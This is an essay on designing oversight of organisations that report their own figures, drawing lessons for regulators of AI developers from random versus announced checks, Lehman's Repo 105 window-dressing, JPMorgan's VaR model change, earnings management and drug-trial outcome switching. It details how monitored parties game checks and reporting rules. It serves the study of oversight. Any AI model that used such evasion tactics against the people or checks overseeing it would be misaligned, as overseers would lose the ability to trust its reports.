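*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares a school deciding whether to reveal its exam questions with police deciding how to deter speeding. If drivers know which stretch of road the police are watching, they slow down there and speed elsewhere. Otherwise, they may slow down everywhere, or they may decide that the risk is small and slow down nowhere. Lazear concludes that the best policy depends on how hard it is to learn and how expensive it is to monitor. The school should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what the test requires, because they need a concentrated incentive, but a vaguer standard works better for pupils who learn easily.

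The same reasoning applies to an overseer with limited staff. Suppose it wants a developer to fix ten behaviours in an AI system, such as deleting files without permission. Each costs the developer c to fix. The overseer can check only three, and it fines the developer for each fault it finds.

If the overseer announces which three behaviours it will check, the developer fixes those three whenever the fine is more than c, the cost of fixing one behaviour, and ignores the other seven. If the overseer instead draws three at random afterwards, each of the ten has a 30 per cent chance of being checked. With a fine of 5c, leaving a behaviour unfixed costs the developer 0.3 × 5c = 1.5c on average, which is more than c, so the developer fixes all ten. With a fine of 2c, the average cost is only 0.6c, so the developer fixes none. The developer switches from fixing none to fixing all ten at a fine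 of about 3.3c.

An overseer can also take a middle course and announce that it will check three of five named behaviours. Each behaviour then has a 60 per cent chance of being checked.

| Fine for each fault | Three announced | Three drawn from all ten | Three drawn from a named five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 0 fixed | 0 fixed | 0 fixed |
| 2c | 3 fixed | 0 fixed | 5 fixed |
| 5c | 3 fixed | 10 fixed | 5 fixed |

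Keeping all ten secret is best only when penalties are large relative to the cost of fixing problems. With a moderate fine, the overseer does better to concentrate its checks so that they are frequent enough to deter. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) similarly show in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional periods of intense surveillance, since the same effort spread thinly might deter hardly anyone.

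Secret checks also depend more on the reviewers' skill. If reviewers miss half the faults in the behaviours they check, the average cost of leaving a behaviour unfixed falls from 1.5c to 0.75c at the higher fine, and the developer goes from fixing all ten to fixing none. With three announced checks, the average cost for each announced behaviour falls from 5c to 2.5c, and the developer still fixes those three. An overseer with inexperienced reviewers might therefore prefer to announce its checks.

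The example assumes that the ten behaviours are equally harmful and cost the same to fix. If three of them cause nearly all the harm, the overseer can announce those three and lose little. If some cost 3c to fix and the fine is 5c, the developer will not fix those under a random draw from all ten, because the expected fine for leaving one unfixed is only 1.5c. The overseer would have to announce that it will check those behaviours, much as Lazear's school tells pupils who find learning hard what will be on the test.

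The overseer can publish the list of ten behaviours, the size of the fine and the method of drawing, and keep secret only which three will be drawn. An examiner does the same by publishing the syllabus but not the questions. The developer has fair notice of everything it must fix, and the overseer can't choose a convenient test afterwards because the three are drawn at random. If the overseer uses the same draw for every developer, the results remain comparable. Neither announcing the draw nor hiding it helps with a behaviour that isn't on the list.

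### Uncertainty about the weights

An overseer may also know every signal it wants but not tell the organisation which will count most. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they could not know which part the examiners would test.

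Their modern examples include the U.S. News law school rankings, which combined several measures using a known formula. Schools cut the number of full-time students to raise their median entrance scores, and created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. In 2010 U.S. News indicated that it would stop fully disclosing its methods. English health service bodies similarly gamed their published performance indicators, and the researchers Bevan and Hood recommended that the government assess them more randomly.

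Ederer and colleagues then ask when this works. In their model, an organisation has two tasks, and only the organisation knows which is slightly easier for it. The overseer wants a reasonable amount of both and pays according to a weighted sum of the two results.

If the weights are known, the organisation puts all its effort into the task it finds easier. The overseer can't correct this by rewarding the harder task more, because it doesn't know which task that is. Offering a choice of two formulas, one meant for each kind of organisation, doesn't work either, because the formula that would get one kind to do both tasks gives the other kind extra reward for the task it already finds easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of such formulas gets both kinds of organisation to work on both tasks.

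The overseers then toss a coin, after the organisation has done its work, to decide which task will carry more weight. Suppose only one task will count, and the organisation could earn 10 points by putting all its effort into task A or 9 by putting it all into task B. If it chooses A, it gets either 10 points or nothing, an average of 5. If it divides its effort almost evenly, it gets about 4.7 points whichever way the coin falls. An organisation that dislikes risk may well prefer the certain 4.7.

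In the version of the model where only one task earns a reward, the difference in effort between the cheap task and the expensive one works out as

e₁ − e₂ = ln λ / (rβ)

as long as the organisation does some of both. Here λ is the ratio of the expensive task's cost to the cheap one's, r is the organisation's dislike of risk and β is the rate of reward. The gap is small when the tasks cost nearly the same or when the organisation is cautious. As r falls towards zero the gap widens, until the organisation abandons the expensive task and gambles on the cheap one.

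The deterrent therefore works through fear of risk, and someone has to bear that risk. Ederer and colleagues show that for any scheme with a coin toss, some open scheme produces the same total effort with less risk. The coin toss is worthwhile only if balance between the tasks is important enough. An open scheme is always better if the overseer already knows which task the organisation prefers, or if the organisation is not cautious enough to hedge. The coin toss is better when the organisation only slightly prefers one task, or when it is very cautious and the measurements contain little chance variation.

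A large bank or AI developer can probably bear a bad score more easily than a doctor or a small hospital can, so uncertain weights may deter it less. In Lazear's model of testing, the school can test only some topics, but Ederer and colleagues find that uncertainty can help even when the overseer measures everything. Hiring more staff would therefore not remove the reason to keep the weights uncertain.

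Averaging is a milder way to make gaming less rewarding. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies algorithms that score people, for example to decide who gets credit. People spend effort on improving their scores, and statisticians who ignore this effort design their models badly from society's point of view. Averaging several models reduces it. An overseer could average several signals for the same purpose, though this would help less if one trick improved all of them.

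### What an overseer can infer from silence

An organisation may also hold information that nobody required it to send. Economists have an optimistic argument about this, which *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in it and may say as little as they like, but may not lie.

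If the label on a box reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer assumes that the box is empty. So every seller with any apples gains by stating the true number, and buyers learn it even if no law requires sellers to disclose it.

Milgrom (1981) applies similar reasoning to a salesman facing a customer in *Good News and Bad News*, and mentions a firm facing a regulator as another case. The customer's or regulator's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The salesman's or firm's best response is to disclose everything.

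The argument needs strong assumptions. Grossman assumes that buyers can check a statement at no cost and that they know the seller has counted the apples. If a developer might never have run a certain test, its silence about the result doesn't necessarily mean the result was bad. Milgrom's regulator must be able to detect that the firm is withholding something. Otherwise the firm can report only the favourable facts.

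A fixed reporting list can undermine this last condition. If the form asks for four results and a developer leaves one blank, the overseer notices and can assume the worst. But if the developer also ran a fifth test that the form doesn't mention, the overseer can't infer a bad result from its omission, because a correctly completed form would omit it anyway.

The loss depends on how many developers would volunteer good news anyway. Suppose the fifth test goes well at 80 per cent of developers. If everyone with a good result reported it, silence would mean a bad result. If nobody volunteered anything beyond the form, the chance of a good result at a silent developer would still be 80 per cent. If 60 per cent of those with good results volunteered them, that chance would be 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.2), or about 62 per cent, which is below average but hardly justifies extreme scepticism. Developers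 may have reasons not to volunteer good news, such as the work of preparing it or the fear that the overseer will expect the same figure every year.

The overseer could add a final question to the form that asks for any other result that might change its judgment. It could then punish a developer that falsely answered "none." But the question would have to be precise enough for the overseer to check the answer. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to verify because the claim doesn't say what "best" means. Similarly, a developer could dispute which results "might change" an overseer's judgment.

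## Financial reporting: when firms and banks calculate their own measures

Companies that sell shares to the public have long calculated the figures by which outsiders judge them. Investors see a company's profits and debts, and bank supervisors also see a bank's own estimates of how much it might lose. The ledgers stay inside the company, but bankruptcies, a Senate investigation and decades of past accounts have allowed outsiders to work out what some companies did to their figures.

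Earnings management is the practice of managers using their freedom over accounting or business decisions to reach the profit they want to report. Much of it is legal, because even honest accounts require judgment. For example, a company has to estimate how many customers will never pay their bills.

### Too few small losses

Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found that small losses were less common than small profits among US companies. They divided each company's annual profit by its market value, sorted the results into narrow bands and counted the companies in each. Small losses should be about as common as small profits, because a company that loses a little money is hardly different from one that makes a little.

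If the distribution is smooth, each band should hold roughly the average of its two neighbours. If the neighbours hold 300 and 500 companies, the band between them should hold about 400, and a count of 250 would need explaining. Burgstahler and Dichev found unusually few companies with small losses and unusually many with small profits. They also found unusually few small falls in profit from one year to the next, and unusually many small rises.

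Based on the size of the gaps, an estimated 30 to 44 per cent of companies heading for a small loss managed their earnings to report a profit instead. An estimated 8 to 12 per cent of companies heading for a small fall in profit managed their earnings to report a rise.

The missing losses don't show how companies avoided them. Later researchers could not confirm that the main method was adjusting accruals, which are income and costs that a company records before or after the cash changes hands. They warned against using the ratio of small profits to small losses as a measure of earnings management. Some managers may have cut waste when they saw a loss coming, and part of the shortage of small losses may result from how researchers scale profits and choose their samples.

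For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. Of those surveyed, 78 per cent said they would sacrifice some long-term value to keep profits smooth, although for most of them the sacrifice would be small. A majority also said they would avoid starting a worthwhile project if it made the company miss analysts' average forecast for the quarter. For example, if a project costs $10 million this quarter and will later bring in $15 million in today's money, a manager who turns it down to meet the forecast gives up $5 million.

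An overseer can use the counting method on any signal with a threshold. If many reports narrowly pass and few narrowly fail, some reporters have probably adjusted their results to pass, even if nobody can find fault with any single report. But the method needs many reports. Burgstahler and Dichev had many thousands of annual results, whereas an overseer with six AI developers that report four times a year would have only 24 a year.

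### Lehman's quarter-ends

Most balance sheets describe a single day, which gives a company a reason to make its finances look their best on that day. Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, used repurchase agreements, or repos, to do this. In a repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and promises to buy them back soon at a slightly higher price. Accountants normally treat this as a loan, so the securities stay on the bank's books and the promise to repay counts as debt.

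Lehman recorded some repos as sales. In these deals, which it called Repo 105, it handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, traces the practice to an accounting rule called FAS 140. The rule treated a repo as a loan if the borrower kept effective control of the securities, and Lehman took the view that the unusually large margin meant it had given up control.

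Lehman used the cash to pay off other debts, so its reported assets and debts both shrank. The deals usually lasted seven to ten days. Soon after the new quarter began, Lehman borrowed money, bought the securities back and returned them to its books.

Lehman's aim was to lower its net leverage, which it defined as net assets divided by tangible equity (roughly, the owners' money in the firm). A bank with net assets of $340 billion and tangible equity of $20 billion has a net leverage of 17. If it removes $40 billion of assets for the day of the report, its net leverage falls to 15. From mid-2007, investors and rating agencies were pressing investment banks to reduce this ratio, and Lehman could not easily sell its property loans without large losses.

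After the collapse, a court-appointed examiner, Anton Valukas, reconstructed the figures from Lehman's internal records.

| Quarter ending | Repo 105 deals outstanding | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without the deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| 29 February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| 31 May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's leverage fell over these months whether or not the deals are counted, so the improvement it advertised was partly real. But each report showed leverage almost two points lower than it was. Lehman could have raised the same cash more cheaply through ordinary repos, with the same securities and mostly the same lenders, so the deals made little sense except for their effect on the accounts. Just before the February quarter-end, the head of one trading group wrote "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do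 it" when asking a colleague for another $2 billion of reductions.

The examiner concluded there was enough evidence to argue that Lehman's reports were materially misleading because they never mentioned the deals. He did not decide whether Lehman had broken the accounting rule. Lehman's directors, the rating agencies and government regulators all told him that they had not known about the deals and would have wanted to.

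Daily figures would have exposed the pattern, because Lehman's balance sheet was larger in the middle of a month than at the end. Reporting a daily average would also have made the trick much less useful. If a bank removes $50 billion of assets for seven days of a 91-day quarter, its quarter-end figure falls by $50 billion, but its daily average falls by only $50 billion × 7/91, or about $3.8 billion.

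The US accounting standard-setter changed the rule on repos in 2011 so that a large margin no longer allowed a firm to record a loan as a sale. Window-dressing, or tidying up accounts just before a reporting date, has continued by other methods. The Basel Committee (2026), which sets international standards for bank supervision, published final measures against it on 16 October. These concern the scores used to identify the world's most systemically important banks, which must hold extra capital. In 2024 the committee had proposed basing most of the scores on averages over the year instead of year-end values.

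### A new model at JPMorgan

An organisation can also change the formula behind a signal. JPMorgan Chase did so in January 2012 with value-at-risk (VaR), the loss a bank expects a portfolio to exceed on only a small, stated share of days, such as one in twenty. Banks use VaR to set limits for their traders. According to the think tank Demos, it also helps determine how much capital a bank must hold, meaning money from its owners that can absorb losses.

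Traders in the London branch of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had built very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. That January, the office's VaR exceeded its limit. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the bank rushed a new VaR model into use, which cut the office's figure overnight from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach even though the traders had not reduced their positions, which they then enlarged. The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

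A new model may legitimately give a lower figure if the old one overstated the risk, but this model contained mistakes. JPMorgan's own inquiry found that one spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate goes from 2 to 3, the correct calculation gives 1/2.5, or 40 per cent, while the spreadsheet gave 1/5, or 20 per cent. This made price movements look half as large as they were. The bank withdrew the model in May 2012 and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter as $129 million, up from $67 million.

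JPMorgan's London office broke its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and the bank reported the breaches to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* (2013) reports that OCC officials told the Senate they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. JPMorgan changed how it calculated one signal, but the OCC also failed to act on others it had received.

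When an organisation changes a formula, an overseer can require it to report the old and new versions side by side for some months and to recalculate past figures with the new one. This is better than fixing the formula forever, because portfolios change and models have faults. With this requirement, anyone reading JPMorgan's reports would have seen that the halving came from the model and not from the portfolio. The same would apply to an AI developer that replaced the program it uses to flag suspicious runs.

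### Low estimates of risk

Even with a fixed formula, a bank can choose favourable inputs, such as prices from a calm period, to estimate future losses. VaR has an unusual safeguard against this, because the estimate can later be checked against the bank's actual losses. If the bank reports the loss it expects to exceed on one day in a hundred, its losses should exceed that amount on about 2.5 days, known as exceptions, in a year of 250 trading days.

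International rules based a penalty on this test. Before the 2008 crisis, a bank's required capital for trading risk was essentially its VaR times a multiplier. The multiplier was 3 for a bank with up to four exceptions in a year and rose in steps to 4 for ten or more. Allowing for bad luck was sensible, because even a bank with a perfect model had about an 11 per cent chance of five or more exceptions.

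A rough calculation shows that the penalty alone was too weak to deter a determined bank. Suppose a bank's true VaR is $100 million, so that an honest report leads to a requirement of 3 × $100 million, or $300 million. If the bank reports $50 million instead and its daily results follow a normal distribution, it will have about 31 exceptions a year. Those exceptions raise the multiplier to its maximum of 4, but the requirement is still only 4 × $50 million, or $200 million. Deterring such a bank would require a further threat, such as a supervisor's order to repair the model.

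Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, used exceptions to check whether banks were under-reporting their risk. They found that after a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its reported VaR substantially more often in the next quarter. This was especially common at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress. A run of turbulent days could have caused some of these exceptions without any intent to under-report. But the reward for under-reporting jumps at certain points in the multiplier schedule, and the researchers used one such jump to argue that banks were trying to save capital. If they are right, reported VaR became less reliable just when supervisors most needed it to be accurate.

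In a 2016 working version of *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig found similar behaviour in ordinary lending. German banks had begun to calculate capital requirements from their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. The banks switched gradually, so the researchers could compare loans under the new and old approaches. The banks' estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points on average. Loans made under the new approach defaulted more often, yet the banks had to hold less capital against them.

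The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk while reporting a lower figure to their supervisors. An error of a percentage point could otherwise have been an honest forecasting mistake. The interest rates are strong evidence because the banks had their own money at stake when they set them. Overseers elsewhere could make the same comparison. When an organisation reports a low figure for some risk, they could ask which figure it uses to set prices, buy insurance or decide how many staff to assign.

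### From accounting choices to business decisions

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts personally. It also created a board to inspect auditors, and required auditors of larger companies to assess the internal controls behind the figures.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* that companies' use of accruals to manage earnings increased steadily from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, then declined significantly. Their use of real business decisions to manage earnings had been declining before the Act, but increased significantly after it. Companies that only just reached an important profit target relied less on accruals and more on real decisions than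 similar companies had before the Act.

Roychowdhury, in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, describes how a company can manage its earnings by offering discounts late in the year to pull sales forward, cutting spending on research or advertising, or making more goods than it can sell.

The last of these is less obvious. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $1 million a year and sells 100,000 units. If it makes 100,000 units, the company assigns $10 of the fixed costs to each, and the whole $1 million counts against this year's profit. If it makes 125,000, the company assigns only $8 to each. It then counts $800,000 against profit and records the other $200,000 as part of the value of the 25,000 unsold units. Its profit rises by $200,000, even though it has sold no more units and has spent extra on materials and storage.

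Roychowdhury found signs of these practices among companies that reported small annual profits. The companies might have had ordinary business reasons for them, but the results of his further tests fitted earnings management better.

The survey of executives found something similar. In an announcement by Duke's Fuqua School of Business, one of the researchers says the team was surprised that finance chiefs admitted to taking real economic actions instead of making accounting adjustments. Their answers may exaggerate this preference, because the survey took place in late 2003, when few executives would have wanted to confess to adjusting their accounts.

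The scandals alone could also explain the timing in Cohen, Dey and Lys's results, since they might have made managers and auditors more cautious about accruals even without a new law. Either way, companies turned to methods that were harder to challenge, roughly as the multitask model of rewards and effort predicts. The change may have harmed companies, because an adjustment to accruals mostly moves profit from a later year into the current one, while a cut in research can do lasting damage to the business. Cohen, Dey and Lys did not measure whether companies and their shareholders ended up worse off overall, and the Act may still have been worthwhile if it made the accounts more reliable.

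### What an auditor sees that an investor does not

An investor gets the published accounts, the notes to them and the auditor's opinion. The auditor can check the accounts against the underlying evidence by reading contracts, tracing a ledger entry to an invoice, asking a bank to confirm a balance and counting the goods in a warehouse. It also chooses which entries to test. In the terms used earlier, the auditor has something close to standing access, while the investor has only signals.

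This access is most useful for catching false figures. An auditor who visited the overproducing factory would find that the 25,000 unsold units existed and that their recorded cost followed the rules. The auditor might insist on a lower value if the units were unlikely to sell, but would have no authority to tell managers how much to make.

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, shows that access can fail in other ways. Its working papers counted an item as material, or large enough to matter, if it moved net leverage by 0.1 or more, typically about $1.8 billion. Repo 105 moved net leverage by 1.7 to 1.9. On 12 June 2008 Matthew Lee, a Lehman executive, told Ernst & Young that Lehman had used $50 billion of these deals to move assets off its balance sheet at the quarter-end. According to the examiner's findings, as quoted in the blog post *Not again* (2010), the auditors met the audit committee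 of Lehman's board the next day and did not pass on what Lee had said.

The examiner concluded that there was enough evidence to bring a claim of professional negligence against Ernst & Young, a lower bar than finding the firm liable. Ernst & Young defended its work and in 2015, without admitting wrongdoing, paid $10 million to settle a case brought by New York's attorney general. Whether or not the firm was negligent, investors gained nothing from its access on this point. An audit opinion is itself a very short summary, and its readers depend on the auditor to report any problems behind it. The company also pays the auditor. Sarbanes-Oxley tried to weaken that tie by having independent directors hire the auditor and by restricting the other services that auditors can sell to the same client.

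Published accounts are still useful despite these problems. Ball and Brown (1968) found that the share prices of US companies tended to rise over a year in which profits were better than expected and fall when they were worse. Most of the movement came before the annual report, as investors learned the news from other sources. The report could still help keep those sources accurate, because a company that exaggerates during the year risks being caught when an auditor later examines its accounts. Rice Business' *10-Q rarely breaks earnings news so why keep it* makes a similar case for quarterly filings, which give investors a standardised record that an accountant has reviewed.

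### Basel's floor under banks' own models

Regulators responded to doubts about banks' own risk calculations with a cruder check, called the output floor. Under Basel III, the latest international standards, a bank can still use its own models, but the result can't fall below 72.5 per cent of what a standard formula gives. If the standard formula gives a requirement of $100 million and the bank's model gives $50 million, the bank must hold $72.5 million.

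The floor limits how much a bank can gain by shading its estimates, but some temptation remains. If honest estimates would give a requirement of $95 million, the bank could shade them to bring it down to $75 million and stay above the floor. The floor also treats an honest bank with very safe loans the same as a bank that shades its estimates. The honest bank may have less reason to keep making safe loans if the standard formula overstates their risk. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reports an estimate that the floor would determine the requirements of almost a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6 per cent at the end of 2021.

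The Basel Committee (2025) reports that the floor was in effect in around 80 per cent of its 27 member jurisdictions by late September 2025. Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and will introduce most of them on 1 January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026). Banks there can keep their existing models of market risk (the risk of losses from changing prices) for another year. The floor is due to reach its full level in Britain by 2030.

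The European Union already has the output floor, with temporary relief for banks, and is debating whether to soften it. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) finds that, of the options under discussion, making the relief permanent would give banks the largest reduction by 2033. France's bank regulator wants permanent changes, but supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands oppose capital relief, according to *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, 2026). *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 2026) reports that a senior French official argued on 1 December that repairs to banks' models had already dealt with unexplained differences between their risk figures.

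The French argument is worth considering, because European supervisors spent years inspecting these models. If inspectors can tell a sound model from one skewed to understate risk, a floor mostly penalises banks with safe loans. But supervisors had approved the models that produced the German banks' estimates. Inspection also has to continue for as long as banks use the models, and it takes much more skill than enforcing a floor.

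US regulators proposed a more drastic solution in March 2026. The largest banks now calculate their capital ratios twice, once by a standard method and once using their own models. Under the proposal, they would use a single, more detailed formula, according to Covington's *Banking agencies propose wide ranging capital reforms* (2026). Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* explains that banks could no longer use internal models for credit risk or operational risk (losses from events such as fraud and computer failures). They could still use them for market risk, where the regulators rejected an output floor.

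National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reports that the regulators would also replace a form of VaR with expected shortfall for market risk. Expected shortfall is the average loss on days when losses exceed the VaR threshold. Two portfolios with the same VaR of $10 million can have expected shortfalls of $12 million and $200 million. A trader therefore gains less under expected shortfall by moving possible losses past the threshold. The bank still has to estimate those rare losses from few past examples.

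### How often companies should report

If quarterly targets tempt managers to turn down good projects, one response is to have companies report less often. US companies have reported quarterly since 1970. On 5 May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, proposed letting them replace their three quarterly reports with one half-year report, while still filing an annual report. Quarterly reporting would remain the default (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). An independent accountant would review the half-year accounts but not audit them (Orrick, 2026). In a review, the accountant mainly questions managers and compares figures, and tests the underlying records far less than in an audit.

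The proposal was still pending in late November. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, presents it as giving companies more flexibility, and supporters hope that executives will think further ahead. Most of the public response was hostile. *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), from the campaign group Keep It Quarterly, reports more than 200,000 comments, 99 per cent opposed. Campaigns can generate letters in bulk, so professional investors' views are perhaps more informative. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, surveyed more than 2,500 members. About 70 per cent opposed letting companies choose how often to report, and nearly 85 per cent worried that companies would become harder to compare.

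Several Wharton professors argue in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC overstates the benefits of semi-annual reporting and understates the harms. British experience somewhat supports their doubts about the benefits. Britain required quarterly reports from 2007 to 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017), in *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, found that introducing the requirement had no significant effect on how much companies invested. By the end of 2015, fewer than one in ten companies had stopped reporting quarterly. However, British quarterly reports were less detailed than American ones, so they may have put less pressure on managers.

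Less frequent reports would also leave more time between the dates on which a company's finances have to look good. With half-yearly reports, Lehman would have had two such dates a year instead of four, and investors would have had half as many chances to notice a change. An overseer that wants to relieve managers of quarterly targets and still monitor the company could ask for reports less often but require daily averages in them. Managers would then have fewer deadlines, and improving the balance sheet for a week before each one would have little effect on the reported average.

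## Drug trials: what patient records showed that the agreed endpoints did not

Drug companies, like banks, calculate most of the figures regulators use to judge them. But they have less freedom to change a measure later, because the people running a trial normally have to state its outcomes, or endpoints, before it starts. An outcome is something the trial will measure, such as the number of patients who have a heart attack within a year. The primary outcome is the main test of the drug, and the others are secondary. Researchers record their outcomes, with a date, in a public registry, as the law in the United States and several other places requires.

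Outsiders can use a registered list of outcomes to catch a researcher who drops a disappointing outcome or adds a flattering one, but not to check whether a doctor's note about a patient was entered correctly in a table. Three well-known disputes, over a painkiller, an antidepressant and a diabetes drug, were about the records behind the published outcomes.

### Missing and added outcomes

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, comparing each article with the plan the researchers had filed before the trial began. All five journals were listed as endorsing guidelines under which authors should report every planned outcome and explain any change.

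| Type of outcome | Planned | Reported anywhere in the article | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 97 | 78 | 19 |
| Secondary | 818 | 451 | 367 |

The articles also contained 365 outcomes that were not in the plans and that the authors did not declare as new. In all, 58 of the 67 trials had at least one discrepancy. The team counted an outcome as correctly reported if the authors openly declared the change, so the discrepancies did not result from a strict rule against changing plans. The team also added two outcomes late in its own study and disclosed the additions.

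The counts don't show how often authors were hiding bad results. Some of the missing secondary outcomes may have appeared in later articles, and the team did not judge whether any change misled doctors. But Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of earlier research, in which eight studies examined how switching affected the published results. Switching favoured statistically significant findings in half of the trials concerned.

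The team sent a letter of correction about each of the 58 trials, but the journals published only 23 of the letters. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected every letter they received, and the New England Journal told the team that it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report. That journal's 22 trials reported all 28 of their planned primary outcomes somewhere, but fewer than half of their 404 planned secondary outcomes. A published plan seems to work best at getting outcomes reported when readers already watch those outcomes closely.

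Each trial took between one and seven hours to check, and the team needed no patient data, so this is a quick first test of any organisation that has committed itself to a list of signals. But the check only compares one summary with another, so a trial that reported every planned outcome would pass even if the underlying events were badly classified.

### VIGOR and the heart attacks after the cut-off

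In the VIGOR trial, researchers compared rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, with the older drug naproxen in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, mainly to see whether rofecoxib caused fewer stomach and bowel problems. They also monitored heart attacks, but stopped counting them for the published analysis on 10 February 2000. The article, published that November in the New England Journal of Medicine, did not include heart attacks in three more patients on rofecoxib.

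The journal's editors later published a formal warning about the article, *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005). It gives the counts with and without these patients, and divides the counts by whether a patient's heart risk was high enough that doctors would normally recommend aspirin.

| Patients | Heart attacks on rofecoxib | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk on rofecoxib |
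|---|---|---|---|
| All, without the three | 17 | 4 | 4.25 |
| All, with the three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 |
| Aspirin not recommended, without the three | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Aspirin not recommended, with the three | 12 | 4 | 3.00 |

All three patients were in the lower-risk group. The editors objected that leaving them out had led to the misleading conclusion that the drug's heart risk differed between people who should take aspirin and people who need not. A doctor who believed this could have thought rofecoxib safe for most patients. The fuller count does not by itself prove the drug unsafe for lower-risk patients, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for that group still runs from 0.91 to 12.78, which includes 1, the value that would mean no difference.

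The timing made the omission look worse. The authors submitted the article on 18 May 2000. From a computer diskette, the editors determined that somebody had deleted some data on heart and circulatory problems from the manuscript two days before that. A subpoenaed memorandum dated 5 July indicated that at least two authors knew about the three heart attacks by then, which was at least two weeks before the authors submitted their first revision, and four and a half months before publication.

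Merck replied that the heart attacks had happened after a pre-specified cut-off date and so did not belong in the primary analysis. The authors made the same defence in the journal in 2006. The editors answered that the company had chosen this date shortly before the trial ended, and that the date fell a month before the cut-off for stomach and bowel problems. So for one month the researchers still counted the problems that rofecoxib was supposed to prevent, but not the heart attacks it might cause.

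Every trial needs a cut-off date, and the rate of heart attacks on rofecoxib changed little after this one. A rough calculation from the editors' figures gives 0.73 heart attacks per 100 person-years up to 10 February (17 in about 2,315 person-years) and 0.78 afterwards (three in 383). A person-year is one person followed for a year. The heart attacks counted up to 10 February were already enough to show a fourfold difference between rofecoxib and naproxen. But the article printed percentages instead of the number of heart attacks, and presented the difference as a lower risk with naproxen when it could equally have been a higher risk with rofecoxib. Reporting the results this way may have misled readers at least as much as leaving out the three later heart attacks did.

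The cut-off date caused the failure here, and a live feed like the one in the FDA's real-time trials would probably have done better. It would have sent each heart attack soon after a hospital recorded it, before anyone was writing an article. But if the two sides had agreed to end heart-attack signals on 10 February, the feed would have left out the same three patients. An overseer can avoid this by using the same end date for benefits and harms, and by asking for late events to be listed separately.

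The FDA already knew more than the journal's readers. In August 2000, Merck sent it information that included the three heart attacks, and the following February the agency posted a review with all 20. The drug's label gained information about heart risks in 2002, but Merck kept selling the drug until September 2004, when a different trial found that it doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke. The FDA had the right count for four years but still had to interpret it, which was hard because naproxen might have been protecting the heart.

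### Study 329 and the label on suicidal events

Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil and Seroxat, in 275 adolescents with depression. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, sponsored the trial. The first article on it, in 2001, presented the drug as effective and safe for this age group. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the company for fraud over how it had reported its trials in children.

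Part of the problem was outcome switching of the kind that COMPare later counted. According to a 2008 study by Jon Jureidini and colleagues, paroxetine did no better than a placebo on any of the eight outcomes in the original plan. The researchers tested at least 19 further measures, and four of those favoured the drug. Chance would usually produce fewer than four, but the measures overlapped, so the four results were not independent. Anyone with the plan and the results could have seen this switching without patient records.

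The suicidal events were harder to find. When something goes wrong for a patient, the trial doctor describes it on a case report form, where staff record each patient's progress. A coder then picks the nearest term from a standard dictionary so that a computer can count similar events together. A doctor might write that a patient had swallowed 20 tablets after an argument and said that she wanted to die. If the coder files this under "mood lability", it goes in the same row of the table as tearfulness and irritability. The table still adds up, but the row's title gives readers no reason to ask about overdoses.

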